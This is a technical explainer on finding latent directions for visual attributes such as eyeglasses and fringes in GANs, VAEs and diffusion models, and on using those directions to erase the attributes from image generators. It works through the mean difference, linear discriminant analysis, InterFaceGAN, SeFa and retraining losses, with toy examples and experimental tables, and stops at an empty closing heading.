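# Finding the latent direction of a visual attribute in order to erase it from an image generator

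## What is a latent direction, and what does it mean to erase an attribute?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Codes that lie close together usually give similar pictures. Some straight lines through the space correspond to features that a person can name. For example, moving a code one way along such a line might add eyeglasses to a generated face, and moving it the other way would remove them. The line's direction is called a latent direction, and the feature that grows stronger or weaker along it, such as eyeglasses, a fringe or a smile, is called an attribute.

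Concept erasure means changing a trained generator, or the way someone runs it, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. One way to do this is to find a latent direction that represents the concept, such as eyeglasses, then measure how much of that direction a latent code contains and subtract that amount. Where to look for the direction depends on the kind of generator.

### From numbers to pictures

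A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator takes a vector z, drawn at random from a simple distribution such as the bell curve, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) likens the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. Ideally, the generated images end up following the same distribution as the training images, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. After training, only the generator is needed to make an image, which it does in a single pass from z.

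A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the code. Its training objective, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out in detail, rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes that stray from a standard bell-curve distribution. Because of this penalty, one can decode a random code z and get a plausible new picture, where the result would otherwise usually be nonsense. The encoder also supplies a code for any existing photograph, whereas a plain GAN has codes only for the pictures it generates.

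A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many steps. Training mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε to get x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1−α_t) · ε, where α_t shrinks as the step number t grows, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. Generation starts from pure noise, and each step removes part of the noise the network predicts. The network is often a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the picture to a small grid with many channels, its second half expands it again, and skip connections carry information directly from the first half to the second. Text-to-image models also take a written prompt as input. Many also denoise in the compressed space of a VAE and decode only at the end. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes this arrangement as the leading paradigm for visual generation.

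### Where a direction can lie

In a GAN or VAE, the obvious place to look for a direction is the input space, called Z. StyleGAN, a GAN for high-resolution faces that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, added a second space, W. An eight-layer mapping network converts each input vector z into a vector w in W. A separate learned transformation for each layer of the generator then turns w into "styles", numbers that scale and shift that layer's feature maps. Because vectors in W don't have to follow a fixed distribution, as those in Z do, training can make W less warped, so that moving in a straight line there is more likely to change only one attribute. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, treated the styles as a third space, in which single channels often control very small details.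 They found separate channels for whether an ear is visible, for its shape and for the presence of an earring.

Diffusion models have no such obvious place. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, examines the candidates. The starting noise affects only the composition, and a modest change to it soon produces a quite different picture. The encoded prompt has a strong influence, but its space has no visual order. The midpoint between a dog and an astronomer riding a horse, for example, gives the interior of a room. The compressed picture that the VAE decodes resembles a JPEG file that has yet to be unpacked. That leaves the activations inside the denoising network. Schaerf generated two images in parallel and inserted activations from one into the other, one layer at a time. Some layers governed structure, others content, and others colour and surface. Their position varied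 between models, so a layer that works for one model is a poor guide to the next. The most important layers are late in the shrinking half of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but at the bottleneck and just after it in Stable Diffusion XL.

The candidate with the longest record is the h-space, which Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) proposed in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*. It consists of the activations at the narrowest layer of the U-Net, taken over all denoising steps. Adding an offset there has a similar effect on different images. The offset's size sets the strength of the change, and several offsets can be added together. But the h-space determines only part of the image. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) swapped the h-space activations of two generated faces and kept the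 noise fixed. This swapped high-level features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place. Timing also matters, because early denoising steps shape coarse attributes and later ones shape fine detail, according to *SCALEX* (2025).

In text-to-image models, directions can also be found in the cross-attention layers, which bring the prompt into the picture. The model treats the picture as a grid of patches, and each of these layers updates every patch by adding a vector that carries information from the prompt. In *CASteer*, Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) look for directions in these vectors because text enters the models they study only through cross-attention. They then subtract the directions during generation without changing the model's weights, a technique known as steering.

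| Space | Generator | What one code consists of | Does it fix the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | GAN, VAE | One vector, e.g. 512 numbers in StyleGAN | Yes, apart from random fine detail in StyleGAN |
| W | StyleGAN | 512 numbers | Yes, with the same exception |
| Style space | StyleGAN2 | 9,088 numbers at 1024 × 1024 pixels | Yes, with the same exception |
| h-space | Diffusion model with a U-Net | A small grid of vectors for each denoising step | No, the background can stay the same when it changes |
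| Cross-attention outputs | Text-to-image diffusion model | One vector per patch, layer and denoising step | No, the starting noise also shapes the picture |

### Moving and projecting

The arithmetic is the same in all of these spaces. If n is a direction of length 1, moving a code z along it gives z + a·n, where the size of a sets how far the code moves and its sign sets which way. The projection of z onto n, written n·z, is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. It measures how far z already lies along n. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) assume that for any yes-or-no attribute, a flat boundary divides the latent space, with n at right angles to it. If the attribute is eyeglasses, a positive projection then means that the face wears them, and a negative one means that it does not.

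Suppose codes had only two numbers, with n = (0.6, 0.8) for eyeglasses and z = (1, 2) for some face. The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so the face wears glasses. Moving by a = −3 gives (1 − 1.8, 2 − 2.4) = (−0.8, −0.4). The projection is now −0.8, so the glasses are gone. Moving by −2.2 would put the code on the boundary, at (−0.32, 0.24).

The direction at right angles to n is (0.8, −0.6), and the projection onto it is −0.4 both before and after the move. Moving along n can therefore erase an attribute without changing anything that depends only on this second direction. But other attributes can change. If hats depended on the first number alone, the hat may well have disappeared with the glasses, because that number fell from 1 to −0.8. This is entanglement, where moving along one attribute's direction also changes other attributes.

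Directions computed from images rarely have length 1, so we divide the dot product by the direction's length to get the projection. For example, the vector (3, 4) points the same way as n but has length 5, and the projection is (3 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 2.2, the same as with n.

Unlike the toy code, a real code of 512 numbers drawn from the standard bell curve has a length of about 23, but its projection onto any fixed direction is typically around 1. Shen and colleagues calculate that the projection exceeds 5 less than once in a million draws. A shift of a few units therefore covers everything the generator would normally produce along that direction. When they pushed codes much further, the edited face no longer looked like the same person.

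Projection can also locate a concept within a picture. Gaintseva and colleagues computed a direction for the cartoon dog Snoopy and projected each patch's cross-attention output onto it at the first denoising step. In a picture of Snoopy, the values were high in the patches that later formed the character, while in pictures of Pikachu and an ordinary dog they were low everywhere.

### Eyeglasses in 2015

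The idea of isolating an attribute by subtracting codes came from work on language. Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that when words are represented as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands nearest to "queen". Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried the same arithmetic on images. They trained a GAN on about 350,000 face crops from the web, without attribute labels, and picked out generated faces that showed the combinations they wanted. Starting with the code for a man with glasses, subtracting the code for a man without glasses and adding the code for a woman without glasses produced a woman with glasses.

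The arithmetic did not work reliably with one face of each kind, because two single faces also differ in pose, lighting, hair and much else besides glasses, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Averaging the codes of three examples per group gave stable results. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave only a noisy overlap of faces. Radford and colleagues also averaged four samples of faces looking left and of faces looking right, and took the line between the averages as a "turn" vector. They reported that adding steps along it to random codes reliably rotated the face. The 2015 evidence for the arithmetic was a handful of pictures, with no count of how often it failed. Later methods compute the same quantity, called the mean difference, from many more images. It is the average code of images that show the attribute minus the average code of images that lack it.

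The paper also describes an early attempt at erasure by a different method, switching off parts of the generator. The researchers drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in 150 generated bedroom images. They fitted a simple classifier to tell which feature maps in a late layer responded to windows, then switched off the 200 maps with positive weights. The network mostly stopped generating windows. Doors or mirrors replaced some of them, and the images lost some quality, though the layout of the rooms stayed similar.

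### Erasing an attribute is different from deleting images

Research on machine unlearning has mostly tried to make trained models forget particular training examples, with a model retrained from scratch without those examples as the standard of comparison. Moon, Cho and Kim (2024) argue in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* that this standard suits attributes badly. A smile takes up only a small part of a picture, so removing every smiling photograph from the training set also removes hats, faces and backgrounds that the generator could have learned from. In many cases, the training set is no longer available.

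Their alternative works on pictures the model generates. The altered generator should produce exactly the same picture as the original for any code that gives a face without a smile. If a code gives a smiling man in a hat, it should produce the same man in the same hat, not smiling. Nobody has a collection of such matched pairs, but a latent direction can supply the missing picture. Shifting the code away from "smile" makes the original generator produce it.

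Smiles and fringes are test cases, chosen because they are easy to recognise and count. Erasure is meant for the unwanted material that text-to-image models learn from web-scale image collections, which are hard to filter exhaustively. *VisualErase* (2026) lists copyrighted artistic styles, recognisable identities and explicit content, and Moon and colleagues add violent images, leaked private information and bias. Gaintseva and colleagues describe weaknesses in the other remedies: filtering the training data introduces its own biases, detectors that check finished images are often inaccurate or easy to bypass, and retraining for each new harmful concept is expensive.

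Erasing an attribute also means preserving the retained concepts, which are everything else the model should still produce as before. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that most benchmarks measure how strongly a method erases but do little to test whether the model can still draw things that merely resemble the target. It also criticizes methods that depend on the prompts used during erasure, because a different wording can bring the concept back. This is a reason to look for the concept in the model's activations, though a direction found there may not cover every wording either.

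### Three measures

Papers on this topic often report three metrics. The CLIP score measures the similarity between an image and a text using CLIP, a network that maps both into one shared space. After a successful erasure, it should be low for the erased concept and unchanged for retained ones. The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute gets a higher score, such as its projection, than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), measures the distance between real and generated images by comparing the means and covariances of their features in a recognition network called Inception. Lower values are better.

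Moon and colleagues compute FID against the original training set, which still contains the attribute, so even a flawless erasure could raise it a little. FID is a fairer comparison between two models that both lack the attribute. The researchers trained such pairs on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In each pair, one model had fringes erased and the other was trained from scratch on faces without fringes. In all four models, fewer than 1 in 200 generated pictures showed a fringe. For a GAN, erasure gave a better FID than retraining (49.8 against 51.4), while for a VAE, retraining did better (84.1 against 85.2). For an attribute found in roughly a tenth of the photographs, deleting whole images barely worsens FID, though the argument that it reduces quality is sensible.

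## How do sampled images yield a direction?

A generator supplies both the pictures and the codes behind them, so one can look for a direction without the training photographs. One draws random codes, generates a picture from each, and sorts the pictures into positive samples, which show the attribute, and negative samples, which do not. The last step uses only the codes, comparing those of the two groups to find a direction that separates them.

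### Labelling the pictures

A person can sort the images by hand. Moon and colleagues built a web page that shows generated faces, and the user clicks every face with the unwanted attribute. The remaining faces become the negative samples. Thirteen participants each took about five minutes to check 500 faces for glasses. In most of the experiments, a small classifier network called MobileNet replaced the user and sorted 5,000 generated faces by attributes such as fringes and beards. For handwritten digits, the researchers chose stroke thickness and slant. Every digit has these to some degree, so they counted the top 10% as positive, and the groups depend on that cut-off.

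With a VAE, one can also start from real, labelled photographs. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (*Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, 2015) trained a VAE-GAN hybrid on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They encoded the photographs and, for each attribute, subtracted the mean code of those without it from the mean code of those with it. Adding the difference for fringes to a face's code gave the face a fringe that matched its hair in colour and texture.

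The direction can only be as good as the labels. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) tried to sharpen the blurry pictures that VAEs tend to produce by computing a direction from CelebA's "blurry" label and moving codes the opposite way. The faces became sharper, but also brighter. He concluded that the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call a dark photograph blurry. So instead of using their labels, he blurred a large set of photographs with a filter, encoded the blurred and original versions, and subtracted the averages. The new direction sharpened faces without brightening them, because the two groups differed only in blur. This method requires an attribute that software can add to a picture.

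Randomly generated faces don't come in such pairs. In *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021), the positive samples for glasses were mostly older men and the negative samples mostly young women.

### The mean difference

The simplest comparison is the mean difference. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative samples, it is

m = (1/N₊) · (sum of the positive codes) − (1/N₋) · (sum of the negative codes).

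An idealised case shows why m should point along the attribute's direction. Suppose that every number in a code follows the standard bell curve independently of the others, and that a picture shows the attribute exactly when n·z exceeds a threshold t, where n has length 1. Split each code into z = (n·z)·n + r, so that r is the part at right angles to n. For codes of this kind, r is independent of n·z and averages to zero. The label depends only on n·z and so carries no information about r, which means that r also averages to zero within each group. What is left of the two averages lies along n:

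average of the positive codes = φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)) · n

average of the negative codes = −φ(t) / Φ(t) · n

Here φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t, and Φ(t) is the share of the curve that lies below t. Subtracting gives

m = φ(t) / [Φ(t) · (1 − Φ(t))] · n,

which is n multiplied by a positive number.

If half of all faces show the attribute, t is 0 and m has a length of about 1.6. If only 5% do, t is about 1.64, the positive codes average 2.06 along n, and the negative codes average −0.11. The length of m is then 2.17, nearly all of it from the positive samples. In a finite sample r never cancels completely, and for a rare attribute most of the error comes from the positive group because it is small.

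The threshold doesn't have to be sharp. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) describes a more general result about the average of the codes weighted by their labels. This weighted average has the same direction as m because the codes as a whole average to zero. By Stein's lemma, the average of z f(z) over normally distributed codes equals the average slope of f, where f(z) is the expected label of code z. If f depends on z only through n·z, its slope always points along n or directly against it, and so does the average. *Estimation in high dimensions* (2014) points out that f doesn't have to be known.

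The mean difference is robust to random labelling errors. If someone mislabels one picture in ten at random, the weighted average shrinks to 80% of its length but keeps its direction. The labelling errors in White's blurry photographs did change the direction, because they depended on brightness, which has a direction of its own.

The method fails for an attribute that sits at both ends of a line. Suppose n runs from faces turned left to faces turned right, and the attribute is "seen in profile". The positive codes come from both ends and cancel out, so the mean difference is zero even though n determines the attribute completely. Bruna and Hsu describe a remedy that compares the spread of the codes instead of their averages.

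### When the codes spread unevenly

So far we have assumed that codes spread equally in all directions. Codes in Z do so by design, but those in W do not. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) ranked the directions in StyleGAN2's W by how much the codes vary along them. The first 100 were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance, and the other 412 controlled only subtle changes. The distributions along these directions weren't bell curves either, so the following argument is only approximate for W.

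Let S be the covariance matrix of the codes, a table of how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. Bell-curve codes with covariance S can be written as z = S^½·x, where x is a standard code of the kind used above. The condition n·z > t then becomes (S^½·n)·x > t, so the mean difference of the x vectors points along S^½·n. Converting back to z multiplies by S^½ again, so the mean difference of the codes is proportional to S·n, which tilts away from n towards the directions in which the codes vary most.

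In the earlier toy example, the direction for eyeglasses was n = (0.6, 0.8). If the first number in the latent code has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, then S·n = (2.4, 0.8), which is 35 degrees away from n. Moving along S·n until the projection onto n falls by 1 also lowers the projection onto (0.8, −0.6) by 0.69, whereas moving along n leaves that second projection unchanged.

Linear discriminant analysis, which Fisher introduced in 1936, corrects the tilt. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the covariance within the two groups:

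w = Σ⁻¹ · m.

In the idealised case, sorting the codes by n·z narrows their spread only along S·n, so Σ differs from S only in that respect and w is proportional to n. In the toy example, dividing 2.4 by 4 and 0.8 by 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8. When the spread is equal in all directions, the correction changes nothing, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes. Logistic regression, another common way to fit a linear classifier, also gives the direction w if the two groups are equally large and follow bell curves with the same covariance. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that swapping one method for the other hardly affected its results, but predicts a larger mismatch where the groups are harder to separate. Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, proved that one can recover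 n from yes-or-no labels without knowing S, by fitting the labels as if they were noisy linear measurements.

The direction n may not always be the better one to move along. Moving along n is the shortest way to lower n·z by a given amount, but it may produce a code unlike those the generator usually receives. Moving along S·n lowers n·z by the same amount with the least unusual change, relative to how the codes normally vary.

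Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue for using the plain mean difference in language models. If a model adds one vector to its activations to represent the truth of a sentence and another to represent an unrelated feature, and the two vectors are not at right angles, a classifier does best by tilting away from the unrelated feature to cancel its influence. The mean difference is the vector the model adds for truth. In their experiments, it classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression did, and intervening with it changed the model's answers more. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* multiplies its classifier's weights by the covariance of the brain recordings before interpreting them, which is the same step as going from n to S·n.

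The disagreement is about whether the model's internal values determine the attribute or are computed from an input that has it. A GAN generates the picture from the code, so the attribute is a function of the code and n is the natural target. A language model computes its activations from a text, so an attribute of the text affects them. Diffusion models also compute their activations, from the noise and the prompt, so the argument for the plain mean difference is more relevant to them than to GANs. However, the experimental support for it here comes from language models, not from pictures.

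### InterFaceGAN's boundary

InterFaceGAN, a method for GANs by Shen and colleagues, fits a boundary between the two groups instead of subtracting their averages. The researchers generated 500,000 faces with PGGAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN. They chose such a large number partly to get enough faces with glasses, which are rare in the training photographs (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *InterFaceGAN*). They trained a ResNet-50 recognition network on CelebA's labels and used it to score every face for smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The same network located the eyes, nose and mouth, which gave them the direction the head was facing.

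For each attribute they kept the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They left out the 480,000 in between because the network makes mistakes on ambiguous faces, such as those of middle-aged people when the attribute is age. They then used 70% of the 20,000 codes to train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The direction n is the vector at right angles to this boundary, scaled to length 1.

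With unlimited codes drawn from a standard normal distribution and labels that depend only on n·z, the support vector machine and the mean difference would give the same direction, because the data would be symmetric around n. With real samples they can differ, because the support vector machine's boundary is determined by codes close to the margin or on the wrong side of it, while the mean difference weights every code in a group equally.

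Shen and colleagues tested each boundary on the 6,000 clear cases they had held back, and then on the remaining 480,000 faces. The table gives the share of codes that fell on the correct side, according to the network's labels.

| Faces tested | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 clear cases | 100.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% | 98.7% | 95.6% |
| 480,000 other faces | 90.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% | 84.2% | 80.1% |

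The clear cases, like the training data, come from the top and bottom 2% of the scores, so the first row is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary faces. Among the other faces, between one in ten and one in four fell on the wrong side of the boundary. When Shen and colleagues got similarly weak results in StyleGAN's Z space, they suggested that the network that labelled the faces might have got the ambiguous ones wrong. This probably explains some of the errors, but not all of them. Every StyleGAN picture has a code in both Z and W, with the same label, and their boundaries in W separated the faces much better. Some of the errors in Z must come from the shape of the space, where a flat boundary fits the attribute less well.

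Even a correct direction can produce a gap this large. Suppose half of all faces count as showing an attribute, and the attribute's score has a correlation of 0.8 with n·z and otherwise depends on unrelated influences. The correct n would then sort only about 80% of all faces correctly, but over 99% of those in the top and bottom 2%. Moving codes along n would still change the attribute as intended on average.

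Decisions about individual faces near the boundary become less reliable, and most random codes are fairly close to it. An erasure method that changes only the codes on the "glasses" side will therefore leave some faces with glasses unchanged and alter some faces without them.

Shen and colleagues assume that the boundary passes through the origin, and they found that letting it shift made little difference to the direction. A boundary through the origin splits random codes into two equal halves, but far fewer than half of the faces wear glasses. Counting every positive projection as glasses would therefore include too many faces, so the threshold for such a rare attribute should be well above zero. Moon and colleagues estimate their threshold from the labelled samples.

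White ran a similar test on the mean difference itself, using CelebA photographs with known labels. He projected each photograph's code onto the mean difference and used the result to classify the photograph. For eyeglasses, this was correct for 95% of photographs with a VAE and 94% with a GAN that had an encoder. These figures overstate how well the method works, because most people in CelebA don't wear glasses and labeling every photograph "no glasses" would also score well. Smiles are a fairer test, since 48% of the photographs show one. For smiles, the VAE's direction classified 87% of photographs correctly but the GAN's only 68%, so the same method can give a much weaker direction in one model than in another.

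### Finding directions first and naming them later

All of these methods start with an attribute and search for its direction. Unsupervised methods instead produce a list of directions without any labels, and a person then names each one after looking at its effect on images.

Härkönen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. They drew random codes from Z and converted them to W before applying the method, because codes in Z vary equally in every direction and the analysis would be useless there. A user explored the resulting components with sliders and named the useful ones. For StyleGAN2 faces, the first component mostly changed gender, while the second mixed gender with head rotation. Applying the second component to only the first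 three layers of the generator gave a purer rotation. The researchers found that their directions tended to be slightly more entangled than those from labelled data.

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduced SeFa, a method that also does without sampling. The first step of a GAN's generator usually multiplies the code by a matrix of weights A and adds a constant. Moving the code by a·n therefore adds a·A·n to that step's output, whatever the code was. If A·n is zero, the picture doesn't change. SeFa looks for the directions n of length 1 that make A·n as long as possible, which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. This takes less than a second per model. *OptGAN* (2022) shows that SeFa is roughly a principal component analysis of the weights, whereas Härkönen and colleagues analysed the codes.

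A third approach trains the directions. Voynov and Babenko (2020) proposed it in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* as the first unsupervised method of this kind, and *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) explains how it works. The generator makes one picture from a random code and another from the same code shifted along one of several candidate directions. A second network receives both pictures and predicts which direction was used. Training adjusts this network and the candidate directions together, which favours directions whose effects are easy to tell apart and similar in every picture. Unlike principal components, the directions don't have to be at right angles to each other.

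These methods can find attributes for which no classifier is available, but they may not find the attribute one wants to erase. SeFa found directions for hair colour, hairstyle and brightness, but failed on eyeglasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses change too little of the picture to rank among the largest variations. When they moved 2,000 PGGAN faces along the SeFa direction they had to use for glasses, a classifier's score for glasses rose by only 0.09, while the score for male gender rose by 0.55 and the score for age by 0.46. InterFaceGAN's direction, which was found using labels, raised the glasses score by 0.24, but it also raised the gender score by 0.37.

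## How does a direction become a GAN or VAE that no longer produces the attribute?

Moon and colleagues use the eyeglasses direction to retrain the generator, so that codes that used to give faces with glasses now give faces without them, with no editing of the codes. They retrain the generator because anyone with a copy of the weights could leave out a separate program that shifted those codes. The new generator runs exactly as the old one did, with no threshold or extra step.

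### The training procedure

The user's clicks on generated images give the mean difference m, and dividing m by its length gives a unit direction n. The projection p = n·z of a new code z is a score for the attribute, and a threshold t turns that score into a yes-or-no decision. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) implemented this method for VAEs to compare it with their own, setting t halfway between the average projections of the positive and negative samples.

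Training needs two copies of the generator. One of them, G, keeps its weights and supplies pictures to imitate. The other, G′, starts out identical and changes. Each training step repeats the following for a batch of codes:

1. Draw a random code z and compute its projection p.
2. If p is at most t, the target is G(z), the picture that the original generator makes from this code.
3. If p is greater than t, shift the code back to ẑ = z − (p − t)·n. The target is then G(ẑ).
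4. Give the unshifted code z to G′, compare its picture with the target, and adjust the weights of G′ to reduce the difference.

Three losses measure the difference. In the formulas below, s is 1 if p exceeds t and 0 otherwise, and ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values.

Reconstruction loss: L_recon = average of (1 − s) · ‖G′(z) − G(z)‖₁

Unlearning loss: L_unlearn = average of s · ‖G′(z) − G(ẑ)‖₁

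Perceptual loss: L_percep = average of s · (1 − SSIM(G′(z), G(ẑ)))

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures in small windows, and is 1 if they are identical. A slightly blurred picture is only a little wrong at each pixel, so the unlearning loss hardly penalises it, but blur lowers the contrast within each window and therefore the SSIM. The total loss is

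L = L_recon + α · (L_unlearn + L_percep),

where α sets how much weight erasure gets relative to leaving the other pictures alone. None of these terms requires the original training photographs. For StyleGAN, Moon and colleagues compute the direction in W and keep the mapping network fixed, so that only the part of the generator after W changes.

### One code worked through

In the earlier toy latent space, with two numbers per code, suppose the positive samples average (1.14, 1.52) and the negative samples average (−0.06, −0.08). The mean difference m is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2, so n is (0.6, 0.8) as before. The two averages have projections of 1.9 and −0.1, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.9.

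The code z = (1, 2) has a projection of 2.2, which is 1.3 above the threshold. The shifted code is

ẑ = (1 − 1.3 × 0.6, 2 − 1.3 × 0.8) = (0.22, 0.96),

and its projection is 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.9. G′ therefore has to learn to turn (1, 2) into the picture that G makes from (0.22, 0.96). A code such as (0.5, 0.5), with a projection of 0.7, keeps its original picture.

The shifted code always lands exactly on the threshold, because n·n = 1:

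n·ẑ = p − (p − t) · (n·n) = t.

A perfectly trained G′ would produce the same image from each code as the original generator would if the code's projection were capped at t. A code just above t hardly moves, so the cap doesn't create a sudden jump between codes below the threshold and codes above it.

This depends on using the vector of length 1 throughout. Mandal and Gottwald's pseudocode for the method computes p and t with n, but then subtracts (p − t)·m, using the mean difference before dividing it by its length. The shifted code then lands at

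n·ẑ = p − (p − t) · ‖m‖,

where ‖m‖ is the length of m. This equals t only if m happens to have length 1. In the example, ẑ becomes (1 − 1.3 × 1.2, 2 − 1.3 × 1.6) = (−0.56, −0.08), with a projection of −0.4 instead of 0.9.

A length of 2 does little harm, because it mirrors codes across the threshold. The average positive code moves from 1.9 to −0.1, where the average negative code lies. The formulas for standard bell-curve codes in the previous section give a mean difference about 2.06 long for an attribute seen in 7% of pictures, so the unnormalised formula happens to produce ordinary codes for a rare attribute in Z. In W, however, the length of m depends on the scale of the space. With the same p and t but a length of 0.5, the shifted code would land at 1.55 and keep half of its excess over the threshold. With a length of 10, it would land at −10.8, where the generator may no longer produce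 a convincing face.

The halfway threshold also flags some codes that don't have the attribute. In the idealised case of an attribute found in 7% of pictures, the attribute appears when a code projects above 1.48, but the halfway threshold is about 0.9, which some 18% of random codes exceed. Roughly three in five of the flagged codes would therefore give a picture without the attribute. These codes move by less than 0.6, so their pictures should change only slightly. The advantage of the lower threshold is that codes with the attribute end up well below 1.48 instead of right at it.

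### What the experiments found

Moon and colleagues tested five generators. They used a small GAN and a small VAE for MNIST's handwritten digits. They used ProgGAN (also called PGGAN) and VDVAE, a VAE with many layers of latent variables, for CelebA's faces. The fifth generator was a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, a collection of high-resolution portraits from Flickr, and it generates faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

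The main measure is the target feature ratio, the percentage of randomly generated images that show the attribute. For fringes in ProgGAN, it fell from 6.74% to 0.42%, while FID rose from 48.05 to 49.82, a small loss of quality. Erasure was less complete in a second ProgGAN, trained on the higher-quality CelebA-HQ photographs, where fringes fell from 3.54% to 0.96% and FID rose from 23.54 to 24.00. For glasses in StyleGAN, the thirteen participants who had labelled the faces each checked 500 new pictures, drawn at random from the generator before and after erasure. On average, they found about 48 faces with glasses before erasure and about 3 after, but they often noticed that other features had changed too. On MNIST, the ratios for thick and slanted strokes fell to about the level of models retrained without such digits. An attacker who searched for suitable codes could still get some fringes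 back after erasure.

To find out what each loss contributes, the researchers repeated the CelebA fringe experiment with some of them left out:

| Model | Target feature ratio | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original ProgGAN | 6.74% | 48.05 |
| Unlearning loss only | 0.08% | 52.48 |
| Unlearning and reconstruction losses | 0.38% | 50.93 |
| All three losses | 0.42% | 49.82 |
| Retrained without fringes | 0.49% | 51.37 |

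Using the unlearning loss alone removes the most fringes, but nothing then keeps the other images from changing, and FID rises by more than 4 points. Adding either the reconstruction loss or the perceptual loss recovers some of that quality but leaves a few more fringes. These are single values without error bars, so the difference between 0.38% and 0.42% may not mean much.

The weight α has a much larger effect. At the lowest value tested, 5.36% of faces still had a fringe, barely fewer than before. At the highest, only 0.01% did, and FID rose to 50.57. The results table lists α values from 1 to 5, but the paper's training settings give α = 300 for CelebA. The table's values are presumably in hundreds, because the result for 3 matches the main result.

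The result is sensitive to α because G′ can't match every target picture exactly. If it could, all the losses would be zero and α wouldn't matter. The same weights draw fringes for all codes, so learning to omit a fringe for flagged codes also affects codes that G′ is supposed to leave alone. A rough calculation supports this. The projection ranks a ProgGAN face with a fringe above one without it 89% of the time. If the projections in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, about a fifth of the faces with fringes fall below the halfway threshold, and the reconstruction loss trains G′ to keep those fringes. If G′ matched its targets exactly, the target feature ratio would be about 1.3%, three times the 0.42% that Moon and colleagues measured. The retrained generator seems to have become worse at drawing fringes in general, which helps with erasure but goes beyond what the losses require.

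### The retrained model as a yardstick

Moon and colleagues call the retrained model in the table the oracle, meaning that an ideal erasure would match its results. For fringes, they left 30,709 of CelebA's 202,599 photographs out of its training data.

The oracle is an imperfect standard. According to the paper's appendix, it starts with the original model's weights and trains on the remaining photographs for 96,000 iterations, as many as the original training took. The original model was trained on photographs with fringes, so the oracle may retain some information about them. It also depends on CelebA's labels, because a photograph stays in the training set if the labellers missed its fringe. And it is trained on fewer faces, which can lower its quality for reasons unrelated to fringes. This may help explain why the erased GAN had a better FID than its oracle.

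Even a model retrained from scratch can appear to keep producing the attribute. In *Adapt then Unlearn*, Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023) trained StyleGAN2 on CelebA-HQ without the photographs that showed a given attribute. They then generated 15,000 random faces and used a classifier to count how many showed it. Compared with the original StyleGAN2, the count fell by 98.65% for hats, but only 84.47% for fringes, 72.13% for bald heads and 58.57% for eyeglasses.

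Missed labels could account for some of this, and so could errors by the classifier, which had a test accuracy of 91.93%. Suppose the classifier detects glasses in 5% of the original model's faces, and wrongly detects them in 2% of faces without glasses. After a perfect erasure, it would still detect glasses in 2% of faces, which would look like a reduction of only 60%.

Tiwary and colleagues' method reduced glasses by 93.63% on the same test, far more than retraining did. But they had also used the classifier to choose the generated images for their method, so it, unlike retraining, could learn to avoid whatever the classifier mistakes for glasses. An erased model that matches or beats its oracle may therefore still produce the attribute, or may only be better fitted to the classifier. The 0.42% and 0.49% in the fringe experiment are too close to tell the two models apart.

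### Time, and two other ways to retrain

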